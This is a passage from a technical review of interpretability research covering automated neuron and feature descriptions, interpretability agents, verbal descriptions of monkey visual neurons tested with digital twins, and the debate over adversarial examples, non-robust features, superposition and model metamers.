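Examining features together can reveal incoherent splitting, in which the boundary between features is arbitrary. In one case, a feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activated a second feature. The second feature's description was accurate, and the problem was visible only when the two features were compared.

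Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the autoencoder, not the explainers. If so, retraining the autoencoder would help more than improving the explainer's instructions. But "noisy activation" means that an expert looked at 20 examples and saw no pattern. A feature that responds to several unrelated things, or to a pattern that is hard to put into words, could look the same. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features with several meanings, and features best described by their effect on the output, may need a separate category. One expert wanted to test whether new text would activate a feature, which the fixed examples did not allow.

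The percentages are also rough. Kim and colleagues compared the labels with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had judged with help from a language model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' labels scored 0.60–0.65, while the classifier's scored 0.23–0.29. All three experts still found that noisy activation was by far the most common failure.

Automatic scores detected noisy features poorly. A rule based only on these scores classified 58% of the noisy features in the reference set as well explained. The rule was lenient, because it accepted average scores above 0.35 on scales where guessing gives 0.5. A stricter rule might catch more noisy features but also reject some good descriptions.

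### Testing a description on new images

Researchers studying an image network can generate new stimuli from a neuron's description. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) first select neurons that respond much more strongly to a few images than to most others. They then crop each neuron's top 20 images to the regions that activate it, group similar crops, and match each group to concepts from a fixed list of up to about 3,000. Finally, they give each concept to a text-to-image model and measure how often the resulting pictures activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs do.

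For one neuron, both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" seemed reasonable descriptions of the top image crops. Generating new pictures from each phrase helped to rule out the first, because its pictures activated the neuron strongly only 26% of the time, compared with 98% for the second.

Across the neurons of one network, the average success rate was 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. Part of this advantage arises because Ji and colleagues discarded concepts with below-average success rates before averaging the rest. Without the verification stage, the average was 73%. Discarding bad descriptions is useful, but it means the 86% applies only to the remaining ones.

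The test also misses labels that are too narrow, because "husky" would pass even if the neuron responded to all dogs. A picture that activates the neuron doesn't prove that the words in the prompt identify the cause, because generated images replace the photographs' correlations with the generator's own. For example, a text-to-image model asked for a "curly dense coat" may draw a poodle, and the neuron may respond to the poodle's face.

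The generator also performs worse on unfamiliar kinds of image. When Ji and colleagues applied the method to a network trained on satellite photographs, the generated pictures differed visibly from the real ones and the success rate fell to 75%. Researchers have also begun to use generated images to test verbal descriptions of monkey visual neurons.

### Agents that run their own experiments

In 2024, Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, which can follow up a surprising result, unlike a pipeline with fixed steps. MAIA uses a language model that accepts images to choose each step. The model can look at the images that most activate a neuron, generate new images from text, or edit existing ones. After measuring the neuron's response, it revises its hypothesis and plans another experiment.

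This resembles what Hubel and Wiesel did when the edge of a slide made a cell fire, but MAIA's generated images start as text prompts. If its language model never produces the description "a row of repeated parts", MAIA will not generate images to test it. It may instead generate images of trucks, find that they activate the unit, and become more confident in the wrong description. A gap in the agent's vocabulary can therefore limit both its hypotheses and the evidence against them, whereas the stimuli in a fixed dataset do not depend on the explainer's vocabulary.

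The limit is not absolute, because a generated picture contains many details that the prompt did not specify, and some of them may activate the neuron by accident. If one picture of a truck activates the neuron and another does not, the agent can look for the difference. It still has to notice that difference and describe it in words before it can design the next prompt.

Editing an existing image gives the agent more freedom, because it can start with a photograph that strongly activates the neuron, including any features nobody can name, and remove one part at a time. If the neuron still responds after the agent removes the cab and the cargo, "truck" is probably too specific. If the response disappears after an edit that leaves every nameable part in place, the neuron depends on something the current description omits. This is a version of Tanaka's reduction method, with a language model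 choosing the simplifications. It can show that a description is incomplete even when the agent can't write a better one, but the agent can still edit only what it can specify in words.

Language models take text as input, so an agent can write its test inputs directly instead of translating its idea into another medium. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) sets agents the reverse task of finding the feature that matches a given concept. The agent can write up to 64 texts per request, see which features they activate and revise the texts before choosing a feature. The benchmark then tests that choice on separate texts the agent can't see. This prevents the agent from passing merely by choosing easy examples, but it can still miss a feature that responds to text it didn't think to write.

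There is good evidence that revision improves descriptions by the usual measures. OpenAI raised its scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and revising each description based on how the neuron responded to them. Liu and colleagues used an agent to improve descriptions of Gemma 2 features. It can change the words around a token to find out which context activates a feature. It also revises its accounts of the feature's inputs and effects together, and saves successful strategies for use on other features. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) also uses a cycle of hypothesis, test and refinement.

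But more autonomy does not always help. In the crowd study by Oikarinen and colleagues, MAIA was one of the two methods with free descriptions that did worse than a method with a fixed list of concepts. It was also expensive, costing $65 to describe 100 neurons in one network and $116 in the other, including repeat runs for neurons that got no description the first time. The study used a language model from 2024, so a current model might do better.

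Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, described parts of language models that human researchers had already studied in six tasks. It could design its own prompts and averaged 14 tool calls per part. A simpler system gave Claude Opus 4.1 a fixed set of experimental results and asked for a description in one pass. The two systems matched the published descriptions about equally well.

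This may understate the value of experiments, because the published descriptions are an imperfect standard. Claude showed signs of having memorized the published findings for at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial clues, which would help both systems. Some published descriptions also seemed doubtful. Researchers had labelled one attention head a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this, so Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 passages of ordinary text. It gave the previous token the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that correctly reported this would lose marks for disagreeing with the human label.

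## Testing verbal descriptions on monkey visual neurons

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, applied automated interpretability to neurons in monkey V1 and V4. To test how much of a neuron's selectivity can be put into words, they had AI models describe what drives each neuron and then generate new images from the description alone. If the new images also drive the neuron, the description includes something important about what the neuron responds to. They concluded that short descriptions capture the selectivity of most neurons in both areas.

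### From photographs to words and back

The experiment used digital twins of 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons, based on the recordings that Franke, Karantzas and colleagues used to study dual-feature selectivity. For each neuron, the procedure had six steps:

1. Predict the neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet and keep the 15 with the strongest predicted responses. For neurons with graded responses, also keep the 15 with the weakest.
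2. Have Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro write a detailed paragraph about each photograph, covering colours, textures, layout and lighting.
3. Give Gemini the 15 captions, without the photographs, and ask for one short description of what they share. The strongest photographs yield an *excitatory* description and the weakest a *suppressive* one.
4. Have Gemini turn the description into 15 prompts, and have the image generator Imagen 4.0 draw them.
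5. Rotate each new image to any angle, resize it by up to 10% and shift it by up to 1.5% of its width. Keep the version with the highest predicted response, or the lowest for a suppressive description.
6. Compare that response with the predictions for the 1.2 million photographs.

Gemini worked from captions because models that accept images are poor at comparing many pictures at once, whereas language models are good at finding what a set of texts has in common. The description can therefore include a feature only if the captions mention it. As a check, Lad and colleagues had Imagen redraw photographs from their captions. The copies resembled the originals much more than they resembled unrelated photographs, but that is an easy standard to meet, and the copies varied in fine detail.

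One V4 neuron's description was of a prominent, high-contrast, eye-like feature. From it, Imagen generated round, glossy forms with bright highlights on skin-like textures, and the digital twin predicted extreme responses to them. The neuron tolerated a wider range of background colours than the generated images showed.

Descriptions of V4 neurons typically combined shape, colour and texture, while those of V1 neurons mentioned edges, stripe spacing and whether the feature was lighter or darker than its surroundings. Lad and colleagues treat the V1 descriptions as a positive control, because the procedure recovered known tuning without any instructions about visual neuroscience. But the control was not blind, because Gemini was presumably trained on many papers about edge-detecting neurons and was told that the images activate "a single neuron in a vision model".

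The table gives the share of neurons for which the images reached each threshold. The random photographs went through the same rotation, resizing and shifting.

| Area | Description | Threshold | Images from descriptions | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | Excitatory (205 neurons) | Top 5% | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4 | Excitatory (205 neurons) | Top 1% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V1 | Excitatory (438 neurons) | Top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
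| V1 | Excitatory (438 neurons) | Top 1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V4 | Suppressive (166 neurons) | Bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V4 | Suppressive (166 neurons) | Bottom 1% | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1 | Suppressive (343 neurons) | Bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| V1 | Suppressive (343 neurons) | Bottom 1% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

Success rates were high except for suppressive descriptions in V1. The images reached the bottom 10% for only 59.5% of V1 neurons, and few of the descriptions that missed the stricter threshold met this looser one.

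### How hard is the test to pass?

The top 5% of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000, whereas each description came from the best 15. If a neuron's predicted responses followed a normal distribution, the 95th percentile would lie 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the fifteenth-best photograph would lie 4.2 above it. An image that just reached the top 5% would then be only about 40% of the way from the average response to the responses the description is meant to explain. Lad and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the new images reach the extreme range, not that they match the original photographs.

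The interpretation also depends on whether the scores describe the best of the 15 new images or a typical one. The caption to the published results refers to each neuron's "best" image, while a related figure plots the median. Fifteen random photographs have a 1 − 0.95^15 = 54% chance of including at least one in the top 5%, even without rotation. The baselines of 8–9% are far too low for a best-of-fifteen score, so they probably describe a typical random photograph. If the main scores also describe a typical image, the comparison is fair and the excitatory results are impressive. If they describe the best of 15, a fair baseline would be much higher and could remove most of the advantage. The scores seem more likely to describe a typical image, because the methods section refers to "best-augmented" images, which suggests that "best" means the best rotation, size and position of each image.

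Random photographs are also an easy comparison because a description written for one neuron might pass the test for several others. Franke and colleagues found that images chosen for their extreme effects on V4 neurons in one monkey tended to have extreme predicted effects on neurons from another monkey too. Testing each description on other neurons would show how much of it is specific to the neuron it was written for.

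The free rotation makes this concern more serious in V1, where orientation is the best-known property of the neurons. A picture of a horizontal edge can pass the test for a neuron tuned to 45° once the computer has rotated it. The same description, "a sharp edge between dark and light", could therefore pass for neurons tuned to 0°, 45° and 90°. Lad and colleagues allowed every angle because the image generator cannot find a neuron's preferred orientation. They answer the objection by noting that the same search over angles helped random photographs much less. This shows that rotation alone is not enough, but the description might still fail without it.

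The search may still have contributed less than this example suggests. Lad and colleagues report that it improved the V1 results less than the V4 results, and that the V4 images already evoked extreme predicted responses before any adjustment. The search could also change size and position only slightly. But the published percentages all come from after the search, so they don't show how many neurons would have passed without it.

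### Do the descriptions keep neurons apart?

Lad and colleagues also tested whether similar neurons remained similar after the translation. For each neuron, they took eight of its 15 best photographs and averaged the predicted response of every neuron in the area across those eight. This gives each neuron a list of numbers, and the correlation between two lists measures how similar the two neurons are. They then repeated the calculation with the images generated from the descriptions. If the procedure preserved every relationship between neurons, the two sets of similarities would have a correlation of 1.

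The correlation was 0.49 in V4 and 0.25 in V1. Both are far above chance, since shuffling the neurons' labels produced a correlation above 0.03 less than 5% of the time. But they account for only about 24% and 6% of the variation in similarity. In V1, the generated images reached the top 5% for nearly every neuron but preserved little of the pattern of similarities between neurons. This would be expected if many V1 neurons had nearly interchangeable descriptions.

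Gemini seems to have lost much of the V1 information when it condensed the captions into a single paragraph. Lad and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar two neurons' texts were. In V1, similarity between neural responses had a correlation of 0.51 with similarity between captions, but only 0.23 with similarity between the short descriptions. In V4, both correlations were 0.36. A longer description might recover some of the lost information. Part of the drop in V1 could also be an artefact, because two neurons that share some of their best photographs have identical captions for those photographs.

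### Why suppression in V1 was harder to describe

One explanation Lad and colleagues consider is that many different patterns suppress a V1 neuron, so no single description covers them. If coarse diagonal stripes and fine dots both suppress a neuron, an image based on a blend of the two might not suppress it.

They also suggest that features such as an exact angle or stripe spacing are hard to convey in words, and give three possible causes:

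- The text that language models learn from rarely specifies such features.
- Current models do not reliably recognize or draw these features, even when a prompt asks for them.
- Language itself is too coarse to specify them.

Their experiments cannot separate these causes, and more than one may apply.

Imprecise wording does not easily explain why only suppressive descriptions did poorly. Excitatory descriptions in V1 need much the same vocabulary, yet they succeeded for 96% of neurons. Lad and colleagues reason that imprecise drawing should harm excitatory descriptions more, because fewer images drive a neuron strongly than fail to drive it, but they found the opposite.

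The idea that many patterns suppress each neuron fits the results better. Researchers could test it by sorting the photographs that evoke a neuron's weakest responses into groups and describing each group separately. But this idea does not fully explain the results either, because Franke and colleagues found that the photographs that suppress a neuron most have about as much in common as those that excite it most.

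The procedure may also have made language seem coarser than it is. The instructions for writing the image prompts required Gemini to specify orientations and sizes in natural language, "not numbers or coordinates". But "37° from vertical" is also a verbal description, and it is more precise than "slightly tilted". A simple program could draw stripes from a stated angle and spacing, without an image generator. If those drawings reliably suppressed V1 neurons, the problem would lie in the procedure and not in language.

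### From the twins to the animal

All of these results are predictions, because no monkey saw the generated images. Lad and colleagues call that experiment an essential next step.

The predictions also cover only the 52% of recorded V4 neurons whose twins were accurate enough to include, so the 96.1% success rate means success for about half of all the V4 neurons recorded. A reviewer of Franke and colleagues' study, which applied the same cut-off, wrote that the excluded fraction was large enough to cast doubt on the V4 results. Franke and colleagues replied that V4 tuning is more complex, that the twins lack information about what surrounded and preceded each image, and that restricting the analysis to well-predicted neurons protects their conclusions. This reasonably defends the results for the included neurons. But if complex tuning makes a neuron hard to model, it probably makes it hard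 to describe too, so the success rate may not extend to the excluded half.

Even when a twin predicts its neuron well, its errors may favour nameable features. The V4 twins use features from a network trained on ImageNet, the screening photographs come from ImageNet, and Gemini and Imagen were trained on similar pictures. Suppose a neuron responds to a texture that often surrounds animals' eyes. A twin built from features that help to classify animals might predict a response to the eyes themselves. Gemini would then describe eyes, Imagen would draw them well and the twin would predict a strong response, even if the real neuron did not respond to eyes.

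Lad and colleagues reply that random photographs go through the same twin and do much worse, so shared biases can't explain the whole result. That is correct, but random photographs would also do worse in the eye example, because most don't show a prominent eye. Lad and colleagues accept that the results may not hold beyond ImageNet-like pictures. They propose repeating the work with scientific images, artwork and synthetic stimuli, ideally using twins built from different training data.

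Reviewers raised a similar concern about Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026), *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, whose twin used the same kind of network. One asked whether the network was "just re-stating what it already knows". Franke and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They checked their V4 images with a second twin that had a fundamentally different architecture, and the two twins largely agreed about which images were extreme. One network's quirks are therefore unlikely to explain the choice of images, though a bias in the recorded stimulus set could still affect both twins.

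Lad and colleagues justify relying on predictions by pointing out that similar twins have passed tests in animals. Willeke and colleagues showed one monkey images synthesized with their twin, and these drove its V4 neurons more strongly than matched photographs did. That test covered 55 neurons and used only images meant to excite them.

In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) used models of V4 neurons to pick, from 500,000 photographs, the ten that should excite each neuron most and the ten that should suppress it most. They then showed these to a monkey along with random photographs. For the typical neuron, the median response to the photographs predicted to excite it was at the 98.5th percentile of responses to random ones, and the median response to those predicted to suppress it was at the 5.5th percentile.

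About half or more of these neurons would therefore have missed a bottom-5% threshold, even though their photographs came directly from the search, with no verbal description in between. The models and neurons differ from those in Lad and colleagues' study, and real recordings contain noise that a twin's predictions do not. Even so, the success rate for suppression in V4 would probably be lower in a real animal than the predicted 97.6%. The excitatory predictions seem more likely to hold.

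Gondur and colleagues also tested whether people can recognize what V4 neurons respond to, without asking them to describe it. Participants chose which of two images would evoke the larger response from a model neuron and learned the correct answer after each choice. They were right 80.5% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. People can therefore see much of what these model neurons respond to, which they must do before they can describe it. They did best after seeing examples from both ends of a neuron's response range, and examples from only one end helped little. The test used ten model neurons rather than real ones because real V4 responses were too noisy for people to predict accurately.

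## Non-robust features and other signals people cannot see

Image networks use some patterns that people don't notice and so can't describe. The best-known evidence is the *adversarial example*, an input altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. A researcher might start with a photograph of a dog that the network classifies correctly and pick a wrong class, such as "aeroplane". A computer then adjusts the pixels to raise the network's score for "aeroplane", much as it does when searching a digital twin for a preferred stimulus, but keeps the total change below a small limit. The result still looks like an ordinary picture of a dog to people, but the network classifies it as an aeroplane, often with high confidence. Other networks that were not used in the search often make the same mistake.

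Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations exploit patterns that predict the correct label in ordinary photographs. Many early explanations had treated these errors as flukes of high-dimensional spaces or of limited training data.

### Useful features and robust features

Take a task with two classes, and let y be +1 or −1 depending on the correct label of an image x. For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. The feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label, so that for some ρ above zero

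E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ.

Now let an opponent add a change δ to each image, chosen from a set Δ of permitted small changes to do as much damage as possible. The feature is *robustly useful* if it still correlates with the label afterwards, so that for some γ above zero

E[min_{δ ∈ Δ} y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A useful feature is *non-robust* if this second average is negative, meaning the opponent can make the feature point to the wrong class.

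For example, suppose each picture in a set of cat and dog pictures has 10,000 grey pixels. Half of the pixels, scattered at random, are 0.02 brighter in cats and 0.02 darker in dogs, and the other half are the reverse. Each pixel also varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 1, so there is no shape to see and no single pixel helps much. But a network can flip the sign of the second half and average all 10,000 pixels. The average is +0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, with a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign identifies the animal 97.7% of the time. The average has a usefulness of 0.89. If an opponent moves every pixel by 0.04 towards the wrong class, the usefulness becomes −0.89 and the accuracy falls to 2.3%.

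By contrast, if a visible patch of 100 pixels has a brightness of +1 in cats and −1 in dogs, the same opponent lowers its usefulness only from 0.995 to 0.955.

Some non-robust features are easy to name, such as "slightly bluer than average", which a small change can reverse. People can also see a pattern and still struggle to name it, as the evolved images from face cells showed. Non-robust features mostly illustrate one of the three ways a feature can be hard to put into words, which is that people can't perceive it.

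### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial changes carry real information about the class they push an image towards:

1. Train an ordinary network on labelled photographs.
2. For each training photograph, pick a class at random and alter the pixels slightly until the network assigns the picture to that class.
3. Relabel the altered picture with the new class, so that a dog that the network now calls an aeroplane gets the label "aeroplane".
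4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and their new labels.
5. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

In a second version, the experimenters chose the new class by a fixed rule, for instance relabelling every dog as a "frog". They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. On CIFAR-10 the typical change to a colour value was at most about 1% of its range.

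| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new class fixed by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the random version, a picture's visible content is unrelated to its new label, so a network that learned only from that content would do no better than guessing, which gives 10% on CIFAR-10. The small alterations were almost the only link between pictures and labels. The new network learned, for example, that a certain faint pattern goes with "aeroplane". This helped it recognize aeroplanes in ordinary photographs, so the pattern must occur there too. If the alterations had exploited only a quirk of the first network, learning that quirk would not have helped the second network with unaltered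 photographs.

The rule-based version is stronger evidence. Its visible content predicts the training label perfectly, so a network that relied on it would label real dogs as frogs and score close to zero. The 43.7% accuracy means the faint patterns often outweighed the visible content.

Later experiments repeated the result. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, obtained 62.0% and 33.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random version on five sets of small medical images. The new networks reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on images of possible pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. To a specialist, the training sets would have looked like ordinary medical images with the wrong diagnoses.

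Mouton and colleagues also used *adversarial training* to make a network rely less on such patterns. They trained it on adversarially altered images with their correct labels, which discourages the use of non-robust features. This lowered accuracy on the tissue slides from 89% to 76%. When the experimenters degraded the slides, for example by blurring them or adding noise, the adversarially trained network averaged 46% and the ordinary one 25%. The invisible patterns help on images like those in the training set, but the benefit can disappear when the images change.

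### Bugs or features?

In August 2019 the journal *Distill* published comments on Ilyas and colleagues' work. One objection was that the alterations might contain faint traces of visible features, such as a hint of blue sky around the dog. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random version. These traces explain the rule-based result poorly, because the original visible content was still in the picture, was much stronger than any trace, and pointed to a different class.

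Another comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), concerned the definition of these features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that the sum of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one could count as useful and non-robust, because an opponent could reverse the sum by changing the useless part. But a network trained on such changes would learn nothing about real photographs, so the relabelling experiment is evidence for more than the definition requires.

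Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples carry no such information. Nakkiran searched for changes to an image that fool one network while ten others, trained on the same task from different random starting weights, still classify the image correctly. With changes of up to 3% in each colour value, ordinary adversarial examples made a newly trained network assign the same wrong class 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran's examples did so 0.8% of the time, though they almost always fooled the network they were designed to fool.

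Nakkiran then repeated the rule-based relabelling with these examples. The new network classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, but 75.9% of the time it gave the class that the rule would assign, so it had learned from the visible content. Even with ordinary adversarial examples, the outcome depended on how the experimenter limited the changes. With one limit, the new network followed the visible content more often (40.4% against 23.7%), and with another it followed the invisible patterns more often (33.2% against 27.3%). The 43.7% in the original experiment therefore isn't a fixed measure of how much networks rely on invisible patterns over visible content.

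Adversarial examples can also arise when the data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran trained a network to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, with some noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can tell the squares apart perfectly even if every pixel changes by 0.9. But the network had also memorized the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 reversed its answer on almost every test image.

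Nakkiran's criticism of the definition is that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that gives the same value on every image in the data distribution and differs only on altered images. An experimenter who tests a unit only on images from that distribution therefore cannot find out which of the two it computes, even with unlimited recordings.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not all, so fixing bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples did not fool other networks, and that networks trained on them learned nothing useful. This fits their view that adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks have learned the same patterns.

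### How general are these patterns?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features are still useful when a network learns without labels. They built versions of CIFAR-10 designed to contain mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, and trained networks on each version in four ways: predicting labels, matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with ordinary photographs. Across the four training methods, the lowest ratio was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones.

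Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. Their results are good evidence that these features are less general than visible ones. The results don't contradict the relabelling experiment, which shows only that non-robust features help to predict labels. Training without labels does little to preserve a faint pattern that is mainly useful for predicting them. The results also suggest that two networks trained on the same photographs by different methods may use different invisible features.

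Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind of adversarial example is. For each example that fooled a network, they measured how much it changed the answers of four copies of that network trained from different random starts. They treated an example as a bug if it hardly changed the copies' answers. When each colour value could be altered by at most 1/255, 64% of successful examples changed the copies' answers by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes. When the limit was 8/255, only 0.2% did. Examples made with very small alterations therefore tend to be bugs, while those made with larger ones mostly depend on something that the copies share.

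That shared thing could be a pattern in the photographs or a similar way of storing information inside the networks. A different explanation is based on the second possibility.

### The superposition account

A network often has to represent more features than it has dimensions. It can do this by giving features slightly overlapping directions, which is called *superposition*. The overlap causes little trouble when few features are active at once. But suppose 200 features each overlap with the direction for "wheel" by 0.05. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for "wheel", as though a wheel were fully present. The change would look like noise to people, because the 200 features have nothing in common except their overlap with "wheel".

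*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) suggested a link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested it in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Making each feature rarer led the networks to store more features and generally made them easier to fool. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Adversarially trained versions of a standard image network were easier for sparse autoencoders to reconstruct, which is indirect evidence of less superposition. In the network's last stage, adversarial examples activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as ordinary images did.

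Nobody can yet vary superposition directly in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis can't measure how much of the problem it causes there, though they suspect it may be the main cause. To explain the relabelling result, they propose that adversarial changes activate mixtures of circuits that are useful for real images, so a new network can learn from them. This is plausible but incomplete, because they would still need to explain why a new network would respond to the same mixture.

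Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) provide a possible reason in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their small networks, the features that tended to occur together in the data determined which directions overlapped. Adversarial examples made for one network fooled another only 5% of the time when the data left the arrangement open, but 98% of the time when the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network. In a version with enough dimensions to avoid superposition, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

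The two accounts explain fragility differently. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to the pattern itself, which predicts the label but is faint. Stevinson and colleagues argue that it depends on how a network stores the pattern, so the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another. Both explanations can be true of the same network, and Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but not necessary.

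Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to combine the accounts, using the same kind of small network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the network discard exactly the 70 weak features, which left fewer to store and so reduced superposition. The set-up made this outcome likely, because in one condition the permitted change was roughly five times the size of a weak feature, so an opponent could erase or fake any of them. The network also reconstructs its input rather than predicting labels, so the weak features are fragile but not "useful" in the original sense.

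### The dispute in 2026

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a third, geometric explanation. They started with random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% confident that it belonged to a chosen class. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values, and the resulting images varied along about 3,060 dimensions, while photographs of the same class varied along only 10 to 20. If the region that a network classifies as "cat" extends in nearly every direction, almost any picture is close to it. In line with this, across 18 networks, those whose regions had fewer dimensions were harder to fool.

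The comparison uses different stimulus sets, photographs for people and synthesized images for the network. People also recognize cats in drawings and through static, so photographs alone understate how many images people would call a cat. Even so, the network differs from human vision because it confidently classifies images that look like noise to people. Geometry alone doesn't explain why networks trained on relabelled images can classify ordinary photographs.

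Non-robust features may also cause errors on unaltered photographs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.0% of them, and only the adversarially trained network was right on 4.3%. When the experimenters removed the finest detail from this second group, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly. Some of that improvement would happen anyway, because the group consists entirely of the ordinary network's mistakes, so its score could only rise from zero. Cropping 2% from the edges of the photographs removed about a third of the group, but a similar number of new errors replaced them, which would be expected if many of the photographs were borderline cases.

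Zhang and colleagues also moved the fine detail from these photographs onto others. The network gave the new photographs the same wrong label only 0.17% of the time. The detail misled the network only in combination with the rest of its original photograph, so a non-robust feature may not have the same effect wherever it appears.

Evidence as of late 2026 indicates that some adversarial examples exploit patterns that help to classify ordinary images, while others exploit quirks of one network. Superposition can make a network vulnerable to both. Researchers still disagree about which cause matters most in large networks, but the relabelling result has held up, and it shows that networks can use predictive patterns that people don't see.

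### Why a good description can miss such a feature

The relabelling experiment tests whole networks, so it doesn't reveal how much any single unit depends on invisible patterns. A simple model shows how a unit's description could omit one and still score well. Let the unit's response be a + b, where a depends on something that people can describe, b depends on something they can't, and the two are independent. Suppose that across natural images the variance of a is 0.49 and the variance of b is 0.04. A perfect description of a then correlates with the response at

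√(0.49 / (0.49 + 0.04)) = 0.96.

Few researchers would go looking for a missing feature after a score so far above those in the crowd study by Oikarinen and colleagues.

Now suppose the experimenter uses stimuli on which b varies much more, with a variance of 0.51, while a varies as before. The correlation becomes

√(0.49 / (0.49 + 0.51)) = 0.70.

The description now explains 49% of the variation in the response instead of 92%, although neither the unit nor the description has changed. Adversarial alterations can produce such stimuli because they can change b a lot while barely changing the visible content. The drop to 0.70 does not prove that b is impossible to describe, since a nameable feature that everyone had overlooked would cause the same drop.

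In real photographs, a and b probably aren't independent, since pictures of cats contain both the visible and the invisible signs of a cat. If a and b have a correlation of 0.9 and the same variances as in the natural images above, the description's score rises from 0.96 to 0.995, because b can mostly be predicted from a. The more strongly an invisible feature correlates with a visible one, the harder it is to discover with natural images.

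Automated interpretability does little to separate them. The top-activating photographs contain b, but they also share visible content, and the explainer will name that instead. If a text-to-image model then draws test pictures from the description, the description controls a but leaves b uncontrolled. Feature visualization could in principle reveal b, but Ilyas and colleagues warned that the usual restrictions on it, such as the preference for smooth images, can hide features that the network uses. They argued that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network as long as the network relies on non-robust features.

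### Model metamers

*Model metamers* are two inputs that look completely different to people but produce nearly the same activations in a network. They are the opposite of adversarial examples, which look unchanged to people but change the network's response. The name comes from colour vision, where metamers are lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that people see as the same colour. To make a model metamer, an experimenter records the activations that a photograph produces in one layer of a network, then starts with noise and adjusts it until it produces nearly the same activations in that layer.

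In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues published a large study of metamers for networks that recognize images or speech. The networks classified the metamers the same way as the originals, but people usually couldn't recognize the metamers made from late layers. Many of those looked or sounded like noise.

A metamer shows what a layer doesn't respond to, because the activations stay the same even though almost everything people use to recognize the object is gone. A non-robust feature is something the network detects and people miss. The two are connected because faint patterns that people don't see can produce the matching activations. Ilyas and colleagues used almost the same procedure to build one of their training sets, but they usually started from an unrelated photograph instead of noise. When they matched the activations of an ordinary network, the result still looked like the starting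 photograph. Yet in Crawford and colleagues' replication, a new network trained on such images, each labeled as the picture whose activations it was made to match, classified 81.5% of ordinary photographs correctly.

Adversarial training makes metamers easier for people to recognize, which also suggests that non-robust features are part of the explanation. They can't be all of it, because a non-robust feature in the sense of the relabelling experiment must be learnable by another network from the same data. Feather and colleagues found that networks often fail to recognize each other's metamers, so many of the things a network ignores are peculiar to that network.

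A metamer can expose an error in a verbal description that no set of photographs would reveal. If a unit responds equally to a photograph of a dog and to a metamer that looks like static, the description "dogs" predicts the first response but not the second.

### Subliminal learning

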